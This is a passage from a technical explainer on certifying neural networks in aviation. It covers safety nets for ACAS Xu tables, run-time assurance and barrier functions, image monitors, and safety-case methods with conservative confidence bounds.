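| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
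| Entries to store | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in 512 MB. On a desktop workstation, both produced each answer in under a tenth of a millisecond, while ACAS X requires one answer per second. A few poor networks probably account for much of the VCAS list, because the median VCAS network in the design study left a much smaller share of entries to store than the median HCAS network. A more compact format would reduce VCAS to an estimated 20 MiB.

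The comparison with 4 GiB makes the method look better than it should, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS Xu. For example, HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, although the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. On these reduced grids, a plain array that stores each advisory in one byte would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets in the table. The compact format would make the safety net smaller than the array for VCAS, but not for HCAS.

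Compression may be worthwhile on the full problem, which has about 1.2 billion states in each partition of ACAS Xu. But if the network still got 0.35% of them wrong, each partition would need 4.2 million stored entries, which would take up about 840 MiB in the current format. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the sizes they report as an estimate for a certified ACAS X.

The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. HCAS lists bearings 9 degrees apart and, at long range, distances up to 8,000 feet apart. The software rounds the real encounter to the nearest listed state, whereas the original tables interpolate the scores between neighbouring states. The two methods could give different advisories for the same encounter, and the check in step 2 does not establish which is better.

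The table must also be correct. If its designers misjudged how aircraft move or how pilots respond, some of its advisories will be wrong, and the safety net will reproduce those errors.

An earlier version dealt with the gaps between grid points. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided part of the ACAS Xu state space into 304,000 boxes. They used verifiers to check whether the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box, and stored the table's entries for any box where consistency wasn't proved. Their two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. The networks took up 122 MB and 218 MB, while the stored entries took up only 162 kB and 39 kB.

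This is a stronger guarantee because it covers every state inside a box. However, the study fixed both speeds and set the time to closest approach to zero, whereas the DLR check covered every entry in its tables simply by running the networks. Christensen and colleagues leave proofs over continuous regions to future work. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) already sets out a structured certification argument for the box-based design.

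The runway network can't have a safety net of this kind. A greyscale camera with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels can produce 256^1,000,000 different pictures, and nobody has a table of the right answers.

### Run-time assurance

An engineer who can't list a network's correct outputs may still know which aircraft states are dangerous. *Run-time assurance* uses a monitor that hands control to a simpler trusted function when the main function leaves safe limits. This pattern is also called the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha.

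The standards organisation ASTM turned the pattern into requirements for unmanned aircraft in F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The network may have no conventional assurance at all, provided that four other components do:

- an input manager, which checks the sensor data;
- a safety monitor, which compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits;
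- a switch, which passes on commands from one source at a time;
- a recovery function, which supplies commands that keep the aircraft safe.

The designer sets two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and the monitor activates the recovery function at the inner one. The distance between them has to leave enough time to recover.

Suppose the runway network guides an approach and the recovery function is a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The aircraft is sinking at v metres per second, the system takes t seconds to detect the problem and switch, and the aircraft then accelerates upwards at a metres per second squared. Before it stops sinking, it loses

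vt + v²/(2a)

metres of height. With t = 1.5 and a = 2, an aircraft sinking at 4 metres per second loses 10 metres, and one sinking at 10 metres per second loses 40. A trigger 10 metres above the outer limit would be just enough for an ordinary approach but far too late if the network had commanded a steep descent. F3269 requires the designer to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

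The designer must also work out where the protection applies. ASTM defines this region as

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of states in which the designer can show that a particular recovery function works, and each D_M is the set in which a particular monitor reliably detects misbehaviour. If recovery works in 99% of states and detection in 98%, the protected region could be as small as 97% of states. Collins Aerospace's slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accept that the network may still contain surprises but claim that these will not affect safety, which can be true only inside the protected region.

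The standard's main example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, which the US Air Force has installed on F-16s. The pilot is the unassured function. The system takes over when impact is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control. Run-time assurance evidently doesn't need a theory of the function it supervises, since nobody has such a theory for pilots.

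A monitor whose trigger is set too cautiously will interrupt good approaches, so ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* gives the monitor a trigger with a mathematical justification. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain the conditions. The function h assigns a number to each state of the system. Every state with h ≥ 0 must satisfy the safety limits, and at every state where h = 0, some available control must give

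dh/dt ≥ 0

A system that starts with h ≥ 0 and always uses such a control at the boundary never leaves the safe region, so the designer only has to check each boundary state, not every path the system might take.

In the go-around example, let z be the aircraft's height above the lowest permitted height. Height alone, h = z, fails the test, because an aircraft that reaches z = 0 while sinking will go lower whatever the controls do. Subtracting the height needed to stop the descent fixes this:

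h = z − v²/(2a)

If the aircraft is sinking at speed v and accelerates upwards at u, then dh/dt = v(u/a − 1). At full acceleration, u = a, so dh/dt is zero and the condition holds. With a = 2, an aircraft 10 metres above the limit and sinking at 4 metres per second has h = 6 and can still recover. If it is sinking at 8 metres per second instead, h = −6 and no manoeuvre will keep it above the limit.

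A simple switch would leave the network in control until h reached zero. Wang and colleagues note that this interferes least in principle but can make the controls chatter. Another kind of filter enforces a smoother rule, such as dh/dt ≥ −kh, by choosing the control closest to the network's command among those that satisfy the rule. With k = 0.5, the aircraft at 10 metres and 4 metres per second would have to accelerate upwards at at least 0.5 metres per second squared, and this minimum would rise to 2 as h fell to zero. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to a real aircraft, the VISTA F-16 jet.

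The proof assumes exact equations of motion, exact values of z and v, and no delay. A downdraught or an altimeter error could invalidate the guarantee unless the designer adds a margin. If the height estimate came from the camera network that the filter supervises, the guarantee would depend on the network's accuracy.

The barrier function h is easy to find by hand for a system with two state variables, but not for one with twenty. Wang and colleagues recommend numerical methods for systems with few state variables and a known model, and learned functions for systems with many state variables. But training checks the barrier condition only at sampled states, so the learned function may violate it elsewhere.

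Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, address this with formal verification. They treat time as a series of steps in which state x becomes f(x), and reverse the sign so that the safe region is where B(x) ≤ 0. The condition there is

B(f(x)) − γB(x) ≤ 0, for some γ ≥ 0

This makes B(f(x)) at most γB(x), which is at most zero, so the next state is also safe. The method first uses a verifier to find states where the inequality holds. Among these, it looks for a region whose whole edge lies on B = 0, and checks that the system can't jump from there into a separate region in one step. Any region it returns has a valid proof, but it may not find a region. It also needs a barrier network with a single hidden layer and a ReLU network that describes the motion, so someone still has to show that this second network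 matches the real aircraft.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) proved safety for a system with 13,659 state variables, using only queries to a simulator. The method requires a *monotone* system, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In some traffic networks, for example, letting more cars in never leads to fewer cars later. The method also requires that any state larger than an unsafe one is unsafe. An aircraft's height on approach doesn't directly meet this requirement, because a dangerously low aircraft becomes safer as it gets higher.

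The statistical alternative doesn't need equations of motion. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a function V on sample trajectories and bound the probability that it fails on a new one. V must be at most zero wherever a trajectory can start and above zero in every unsafe state. It must also rise slowly enough that it can't reach its unsafe values before the trajectory ends. For example, if V is at most −4 at the start and at least 6 in unsafe states, it must rise by less than 0.1 at each step of a 100-step trajectory.

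Like a held-out test, this bound assumes that starting states are drawn independently from one distribution. A developer who only wants a failure probability could apply the binomial bound to fresh trajectories without V. The function V is more useful as a possible basis for designing a controller, which Rickard and colleagues present as a later step.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images

Barrier functions monitor quantities like height and speed, while an *out-of-distribution detector* monitors the network's inputs. It scores how much each image differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

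The developer can use held-out images to set the rate of false alarms, but that rate has to be very low. At 600 images per approach, an alarm on 1% of ordinary images would interrupt 99.8% of approaches if the alarms were independent. To interrupt only one approach in 100, the rate would have to be about one image in 60,000, which is too low to confirm with 30,000 images. In practice alarms will cluster, so fewer approaches would have one. The developer could also require several alarms in a row before interrupting an approach, but that would delay the recovery.

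Missed detections are a more serious problem. In the earlier example, the network failed on the 1% of images that came from untested conditions. Even if the network made no other errors, the detector would have to catch at least 99% of those images to bring the error rate down to one in 10,000. A developer can measure the detection rate for smoke or snow by collecting images of them, but that rate may not hold for a condition nobody thought of. The detector also gives no protection when the network is wrong about an ordinary image.

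For these reasons an out-of-distribution detector is better as an extra layer than as the component on which the safety claim rests.

### When the simpler part fails

Run-time assurance needs a safe fallback. A go-around is one while the aircraft has enough height, fuel and engine power, but not after it has slowed down on the runway. An aircraft without a pilot also has to land eventually, and if fog triggers the monitor at every airport within range, each go-around may be safe but the flight will still end without a safe landing.

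The monitor may also fail on the same inputs as the network. If any undetected error by the runway network could be catastrophic, and the network is permitted 0.06 errors per flight hour, the monitor may miss at most one error in 60 million to stay within one catastrophe per billion hours. No realistic test could show that a second neural network meets this limit. And if 1% of the first network's errors came from wet runways in low sun, and the second network also failed there, the monitor would miss at least 1% of errors however well it performed elsewhere.

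The nuclear industry has a similar concern about digital control systems. *GURU* cites operating experience in which the main worry was a software fault shared by all identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. F3269 likewise allows several monitors that use different methods and inputs. The runway developer could compare the network's output with satellite navigation and an airport database, neither of which depends on lighting.

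The usual reason for still using the network is that a monitor can be less precise than the network it checks. A monitor using satellite navigation accurate to 10 metres would detect that the network had picked a taxiway 150 metres from the runway, but it couldn't detect a sideways error of 5 metres. The system must tolerate any error too small for the monitor to detect, or the safety claim depends on the network again.

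### Assurance levels

Under F3269, the hazard from a failure of the network determines the assurance level of the components around it. If a wrong output from the network could contribute to a fatal landing, the monitor, switch and go-around function would probably need level A or B, while the network could remain unassured. The main attraction of the design is that engineers know how to reach those levels with small, hand-written programs.

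The runway sign classifier, one of the level C demonstrations mentioned earlier, was a research system that its developers called certifiable, not a certified product. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets several of EASA's objectives even if the network is poor. A certifier could reasonably accept that argument at a high assurance level for a finite table, but HCAS and VCAS are only proofs of concept.

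According to F3269, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions when the committee wrote it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, one of whom was an FAA employee, explained the reasoning behind the 2021 revision, but a standard does not become an accepted means of compliance because a regulator's staff took part. An applicant should therefore agree the method with the authority before building a system around it.

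## Safety arguments that state their theoretical doubts

An applicant who has a good test result, a proof or a reliable fallback must still explain why it makes the product safe enough. A safety case sets out this explanation in writing so that a certifier can challenge it. For a neural network, the safety case should also show which assumptions each guarantee depends on and how much of the safety claim would still hold if one of them were false.

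### What goes into a safety case

Under the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a safety case has four main ingredients:

- a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network gives a wrong answer on at most one image in 10,000";
- evidence, such as test reports, proofs and maintenance records;
- an argument, which explains why the evidence or a set of smaller claims supports the main claim;
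- context, which fixes what the claim is about, including the version of the network, the camera and the operating conditions.

The argument should include the binomial bound because it is the reason to believe that the evidence, an error-free test on 30,000 images, supports the requirement. Few certifiers will doubt the bound itself, but more may doubt that its assumptions hold for this camera and this network, so the safety case needs to state those assumptions explicitly.

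### GSN, AMLAS and Assurance 2.0

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. One kind of arrow shows what supports a claim, and another attaches context, including assumptions. In the runway case, the assumption "the test images are independent" would be attached to the step that uses the binomial bound. Readers can then see the assumption, but basic GSN does not require any argument or evidence to support it.

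Version 3 of the GSN standard added extensions that let an author attach a separate confidence argument explaining why a particular link deserves trust, and let a reviewer add challenges to the diagram. Some of the notation's meaning is still unsettled. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) lists open issues that include how context affects claims and how to combine supporting arguments that depend on one another. A GSN diagram therefore doesn't determine how much of the top claim still holds when an assumption fails.

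*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines safety case patterns for machine learning with a process for producing the evidence they need. The process runs from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. AMLAS requires developers to justify many assumptions rather than just declare them. For example, the assumption that the data match the conditions of use becomes a requirement on the data, with its own claim and evidence. However, AMLAS has no formula for weakening the top claim when the evidence is only partly convincing.

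Assurance 2.0 is the strictest of the three methods. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that each step can have a *side-claim*, which states the conditions under which the reasoning works. A theorem's assumptions go there, and each needs its own evidence or at least an expert's recorded estimate of how likely it is to be true. Reviewers check the logic and search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a step might be wrong, before they put numbers on their confidence.

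*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, and an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is accurate. When a theorem's assumption fails, the defeater is usually undercutting. The network did get all 30,000 images right, but that result no longer supports the claim of one error in 10,000.

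According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Assurance 2.0 treats a claim with an unanswered defeater, and every claim above it, as unsupported until someone refutes the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt.

### The runway case in full

In the style of Assurance 2.0, the runway case has three claims, each supporting the next:

1. The network made no errors on the 30,000 held-out images.
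2. Its error rate on images from the same source is at most one in 10,000, by the binomial bound at 95% confidence. The side-claim is that the images are independent, the labels are right and nobody used the images to choose the network.
3. The installed network's error rate in service is at most one in 10,000. The side-claim is that images in service come from the same source as the test images and that the installed network behaves like the tested one.

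The third claim is the top claim. Each assumption has a matching defeater.

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it | If the defeater is true |
|---|---|---|
| Many test images show the same approach, so they are not independent | Records showing one image from each of 30,000 approaches, picked at random | Count approaches instead of images; 1,000 approaches support only 0.3% |
| Images in service come from a different source | Recordings of real approaches, compared with the test set by airport, season, weather and camera | Narrow the operating conditions or collect a new test set |
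| The labels share a systematic mistake | A second team's labels for a sample of images, based on airport surveys | Correct the labels and count the errors again |
| The team used the test images to choose the network | An access log from an independent laboratory | Allow for the number of attempts or use new images |
| The installed network differs from the tested one | Results for the same 30,000 images on the flight hardware | Use the results from the flight hardware |

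The network matched every label, so scattered labelling mistakes are unlikely. A systematic mistake is more worrying. If the labellers had marked wide taxiways as runways in both the training and the test images, the network could have learned the mistake and still scored perfectly.

Good records of how the developer collected the images can settle the doubt about independence. No amount of evidence can fully remove the doubt about the source, because it partly concerns the future. Recordings can show that last year's approaches resembled the test set, but next winter's may differ.

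Assurance 2.0 allows residual doubts only if they pose little risk, judged by how likely the problem is and how bad its worst consequence would be. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a limited number of minor doubts, such as ten warnings from a code-checking tool but not a hundred. Any doubt above the risk threshold must be eliminated or mitigated before the case is complete.

### How doubt limits the claim

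Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the runway network's error rate in service is at most one in 10,000, and needs to know the chance of a wrong answer on the next image. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives a figure for that chance that is certain not to be too optimistic.

Write y for the claimed limit on the error rate and x for the doubt about that claim. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the worst error rate it allows is y. With probability x the claim is false, and since the assessor has said nothing about how bad things could then be, the worst case is a network that is always wrong. Adding the two gives

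chance of a wrong answer ≤ (1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

With y = 0.0001 and x = 0.01, the bound is 0.010099, or about 1%, which is a hundred times the permitted error rate. Almost all of it comes from the doubt, because the bound would still be 1% even if y were zero.

The formula treats doubt and the claimed probability of failure identically, so a strong claim is useful only with equally strong confidence. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert who claims a probability of one in 10,000 must be 99.91% sure of that claim to justify using a figure of one in 1,000. Kaindl and Kramer proposed using a network's error bound to calculate how often a hazard will occur. An assessor with a 1% doubt about the bound would have to use 1% instead, unless something limits the harm.

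To set x in this formula, the assessor has to judge how likely this particular claim is to be true. The test's 95% confidence describes the testing method, so x is not just the remaining 5%. Bad luck in sampling is also much less dangerous than a false assumption. If all the assumptions hold, a network that errs on one image in 1,000 has less than one chance in ten trillion of getting 30,000 images right, so a network that passes by luck is probably not much worse than the limit. But if the images in service come from a different source than the test images, the test sets no limit on the network's error rate in service.

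### Limiting the harm when an assumption fails

The bound improves a great deal if something else limits the error rate when the claim is false. Write h for that limit, which replaces the 1 in the formula:

chance of a wrong answer ≤ (1 − x) · y + x · h

Bloomfield and Rushby give the same calculation for risk in general, weighting the risk if the argument is correct and the risk if it is not.

Suppose the landing system rejects any answer that conflicts with satellite navigation and an airport database, and engineers can show that this catches at least 99% of wrong answers, even on unfamiliar images. Then h is 1%. Counting only the wrong answers that get through, and giving the check no credit when the assumptions hold, the bound is

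0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

or two in 10,000. If the check also catches 99% of the network's ordinary mistakes, the bound is about one in 10,000.

The check needs a safety argument too. An independent 5% doubt about whether the check works at all raises the bound from two in 10,000 to about seven in 10,000. If the same event could disable both the network and the check, the doubts are not independent, and the bound could return to 1%.

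The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s followed similar reasoning. Bishop and colleagues recount that the reactor's main protection software was originally allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup system. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence.

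Nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in either figure or how confident they needed to be. A study group set up afterwards discussed requiring applicants to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", by analogy with the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. By 2011 nobody had adopted the suggestion.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Successful use can reduce the doubt. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability for every possible error rate, and updates it as results come in. Few experts can state a complete prior honestly. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains how *conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this problem by having the assessor state only a few beliefs. The method updates every prior that fits those beliefs, and the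 assessor uses the worst result.

The simplest version needs three inputs: the claimed limit y, the doubt x and the number n of new uses without an error. Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on an error rate of exactly y and probability x on a single higher rate z. After n correct answers, the chance of an error on the next use is

[ (1 − x) · y(1 − y)ⁿ + x · z(1 − z)ⁿ ] / [ (1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ ]

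where z takes whatever value makes the result largest. The table applies this to the runway network, with y at one in 10,000 and x at 1%. Each use is one image from a separate, randomly chosen approach.

| New approaches without an error | Bound on the chance of an error on the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 101 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 4.5 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 in 10,000 |

The bound falls quickly because the first correct answer rules out a network that is always wrong. After 100 correct answers, the worst remaining value of z is about 1%, and with a 1% doubt this adds little to the risk. The developer can't count the original 30,000 images as new uses, because the assessor already relied on them when stating the 99% belief.

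This version never gives a bound below y, however many successes there are. Bishop and colleagues get around that by letting the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is 50% and the expert is 99% sure of a limit of 5 in 10,000, then 1,000 correct answers lower the bound to 1.9 in 10,000. An expert could reasonably hold such a belief about a small, formally verified program, or perhaps a safety net that covers a finite table, but hardly about a network that reads camera images.

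The method also assumes that the new uses are representative of future ones. A hundred good landings in summer may remove the doubt about whether the test set resembled summer approaches, but they provide little evidence about approaches in snow. The table therefore applies only to doubts that the new approaches would have exposed.

Finally, whoever checks the answers must notice every error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a bug makes the scoring program mark every answer as right, and the assessor expects the network's error rate to be exactly the permitted rate. Such a network has a 5% chance of passing a correctly scored test on 30,000 images, but the faulty program would pass it every time. After an error-free result, the probability of a bug rises from 1% to about 17%. The developer can easily address this defeater by giving the scoring program some deliberately wrong answers.

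A bound for one use also needs care when applied to many. With x at 1% and no new evidence, the network's worst-case chance of getting all of the next 600 approaches right is 93%. Treating each approach as a separate 1% risk would give only 0.2%, which is wrong because the doubt concerns a single fact that is either true or false for all 600. Bishop and colleagues warn that each measure of reliability needs its own worst-case calculation.

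### Arguments with two legs

A safety case can also support the same claim with two different arguments. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) compares this to running two different versions of a program. Two versions may be more reliable together than either is alone, and two arguments might likewise give more confidence than one.

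Suppose one leg of the runway case is the held-out test, and the other is a proof that the network is right about every image a simulator can produce, together with evidence that real approaches look like the simulated ones. The assessor has a 10% doubt about each leg. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both legs fail is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

so the doubt about the claim falls to 1%.

But both legs may depend on the same list of operating conditions. If this list leaves out something important, such as smoke, both legs would fail together. If the chance of such an omission is 3% and the total doubt about each leg is still 10%, the combined doubt is about 3.5% instead of 1%. If the assessor knows nothing about how the doubts are related, the combined doubt could be as high as 10%, in which case the second leg would add nothing.

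Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn that if two subclaims each have 49% confidence, their combined confidence is 74% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. In another example, they combine testing at 95% confidence with code analysis at 90% to get 99.5%, then multiply by 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two are independent and adequate, which lowers the result to 89.5%.

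That last step seems too harsh if independence is the only concern, because it leaves less confidence than testing alone. If independence failed, testing would still give 95% confidence, and using that figure for this case would bring overall confidence to about 99%. The lower figure makes sense only if a false side-claim could invalidate both legs.

### Do safety cases find flaws?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British military aircraft, the Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, but it had not identified the danger in time.

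The official review, led by Haddon-Cave, was scathing about how the safety case was produced. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems gave the misleading impression in 2004 that the work was complete and didn't disclose how many hazards it had left "Open" or "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how a widespread assumption that the aircraft was already safe reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise.

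Safety cases may encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because their authors start with the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for support. The review recommended calling them "Risk Cases" instead. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, it also recommended that they be succinct, easy to understand and written in-house.

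Under Assurance 2.0, each open hazard would have been an unanswered defeater, and the top claim would have had no support. That might have prevented the sign-off, but only if the people who knew about the hazards had recorded them honestly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a possible defeater. An independent reviewer is more likely than the author to raise that bias, and could have a similar effect on a GSN or AMLAS case.

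One disaster isn't enough to judge whether safety cases do more good than harm, and the wider evidence is thin. Sujan (2016) cites criticism that poor practice encouraged a tick-box approach, as well as studies that found little evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory tool. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept confirmation bias as a credible objection but reject others for resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write a safety case at the end of a project. They also point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective and worth their cost. Habli and Hawkins helped to write AMLAS, so they are not neutral, but their point is fair, because a regulator that gave up safety cases would probably have to rely on something equally unproven.

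Sizewell B is a modest counterexample. Assessors there found the evidence for a claim too weak and looked again at the whole plant. The runway case could be useful in the same way if the reviewers have the authority to reject the claim of one in 10,000.

### Should confidence be a number?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and found that all could give implausible results. In one example, which Bloomfield and Rushby retell, a system is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

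In one example, two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence have an average confidence of 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9%, although the evidence hasn't changed. An applicant could exploit this by dividing up the favourable parts of a safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject the first argument on logical grounds before calculating anything, because a list with 0.01% confidence is obviously not good enough. They call the second example contrived, since each tenth of the evidence should earn less confidence than the whole. That answer is reasonable if assessors do lower their figures, but the arithmetic does not require them to.

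Their results give another reason for caution. They apply seven formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, and the answers range from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the subclaims are related. An assessor who chose the wrong formula could therefore make a weak case look excellent with the same evidence. They also no longer recommend two of their earlier formulas for general use, because these always gave very low confidence in the top claim.

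Many practitioners are also sceptical. Bloomfield and Rushby cite interviews in which practitioners doubted that a nuanced judgement could be reduced to a number. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an alternative that counts defeaters, so "4|5" means the author has resolved four out of five. This avoids invented probabilities, but the runway case would score 4|5 whether the unresolved defeater was a missing access log or a camera that sees nothing in fog.

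Verbal estimates can also be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers expressed serious doubts in words.

Numerical estimates of doubt seem most useful for deciding what to work on next, and least useful as a pass mark. Without a cross-check, if the runway developer tested another 270,000 images without an error, the bound on the chance that the next answer is wrong would fall only from 1.010% to 1.001%. Halving the doubt about whether the test images match those in service would nearly halve the bound. Reducing that doubt would still be the better choice if the assessor's 1% were really 0.5% or 3%.

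## Keeping an argument valid when the model or the theory changes

A certifier approves the runway safety case for a specific network and set of operating conditions, based on the scientific knowledge available at the time. The developer may later retrain the network, airport conditions may drift, or researchers may revise the theory behind the argument. Each change undermines different parts of the case.

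| Part of the runway case | Network retrained | World drifts | Theory revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free test on 30,000 images | Says nothing about the new network | True of the old images, perhaps not of those in service | Stands, because it uses only elementary probability |
| Proofs by a verifier | Need a new run on the new weights | Still true, but may cover the wrong images | Stand, unless the verifier's method proves unsound |
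| Checks on the flight hardware | Need repeating | Stand | Stand |
| Monitor and go-around | Stand, if their proof never relied on the network | Triggers may need resetting | Stand, because they rest on mechanics |
| Reasons for the network's size and settings | Need another look | Mostly stand | May fail |

Drift is the hardest of these changes to notice because nothing on the aircraft has changed. A revised theory doesn't change the network or its error rate, only the reasons for believing claims about them. A developer who keeps unsettled theory out of the main claim will therefore have little to redo when the theory is revised.

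### Retraining the runway network

Suppose that after the network's first winter in service, pilots report that it misses snow-covered runways. The developer adds 50,000 labelled snow images to the original million and retrains the network. Whether the 30,000 held-out images can test the new network depends on what the team has done with them since.

In the best case, nobody has looked at them, and the team knows only that the old network passed. As with any reused test set, the developer must then split the 5% between the two networks, which gives each a limit of

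ln(2/0.05)/30,000 ≈ 1.2 in 10,000

so the new network would miss the requirement even with a perfect score. About 36,900 images would have been enough for both.

More probably, the engineers who investigated the snow problem looked at the held-out images. The old network had classified them all correctly, but with the least confidence on a few dozen snowy runways, so the team collected more training images like those. The test images have therefore influenced the new network, although none of them is in its training set. Its score on them will tend to overstate its accuracy, and no simple correction exists, because nobody can count the choices the engineers might have made. EASA warns in Issue 02 that a further iteration after testing "may invalidate the test data set" and require a new one.

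The old test set may also contain too few images of snow. If 300 of its images (1%) show snow, getting all 300 right only supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate in snow.

The developer can save some labelling by running both networks on fresh recordings and asking people to label only the images on which they disagree. For the same mixture of images,

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate at which the new network is wrong and the old one was right

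If 30,000 fresh images contain no case of the second kind, each term is at most one in 10,000, so the bound on their total is twice what the requirement allows. With 60,000 images in each test, each bound would be half as large and the total would just meet the requirement, with at least 90% confidence overall. A safety case that starts with some margin can accommodate a change that would otherwise require a full new test.

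### Indicators and dynamic safety cases

UL 4600, the safety-case standard for autonomous products, uses *safety performance indicators* to detect claims that have stopped being true. Each indicator is a measurement and a threshold that the developer fixes in advance for a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as doubtful and reopen it, along with every claim that depends on it, even if there has been no accident.

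For the runway network, someone could label one randomly chosen image from each approach. With 10,000 approaches a month, a network at the permitted rate would make one error a month on average. If four errors in a month triggered a review, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every four years. A tenfold rise in the error rate would almost certainly trigger a review in the first month, but a threefold rise would take about three months to detect on average.

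Indicators based on inputs can give earlier warning because they need no labels. The developer could track how many approaches involve snow or low sun and compare the figures with the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for recording both the range and the distribution of each parameter in that domain. With the distribution recorded, the developer would notice if snow went from 1% of approaches to 5%. Conformal methods can sometimes correct for such a shift. When they can't, the operator may have to restrict the system until the developer has new evidence.

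A *dynamic safety case*, which Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2015, links measurements like these to the argument. The developer identifies the assumptions most likely to fail, monitors data about them, analyses how a change affects confidence in the claims, and responds by changing the system or the argument. The links and the rules for responding are set in advance. If the share of snowy approaches rises, the software can mark the claim about service conditions as open without changing the status of the claim about flight hardware, so engineers repeat only the affected work.

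The software can follow only the links that someone has recorded. If nobody listed smoke as a condition, the software could continue to mark the safety case as valid throughout a summer of wildfires. Updating the argument automatically also raises the question of who has the authority to approve the change, because the certifier approved an earlier version. A developer might reasonably let software withdraw a claim but not restore one.

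### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new marketing submission for each. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of the intended modifications;
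- a protocol for making and testing them, covering data, retraining, pass marks and how updates reach users;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another.

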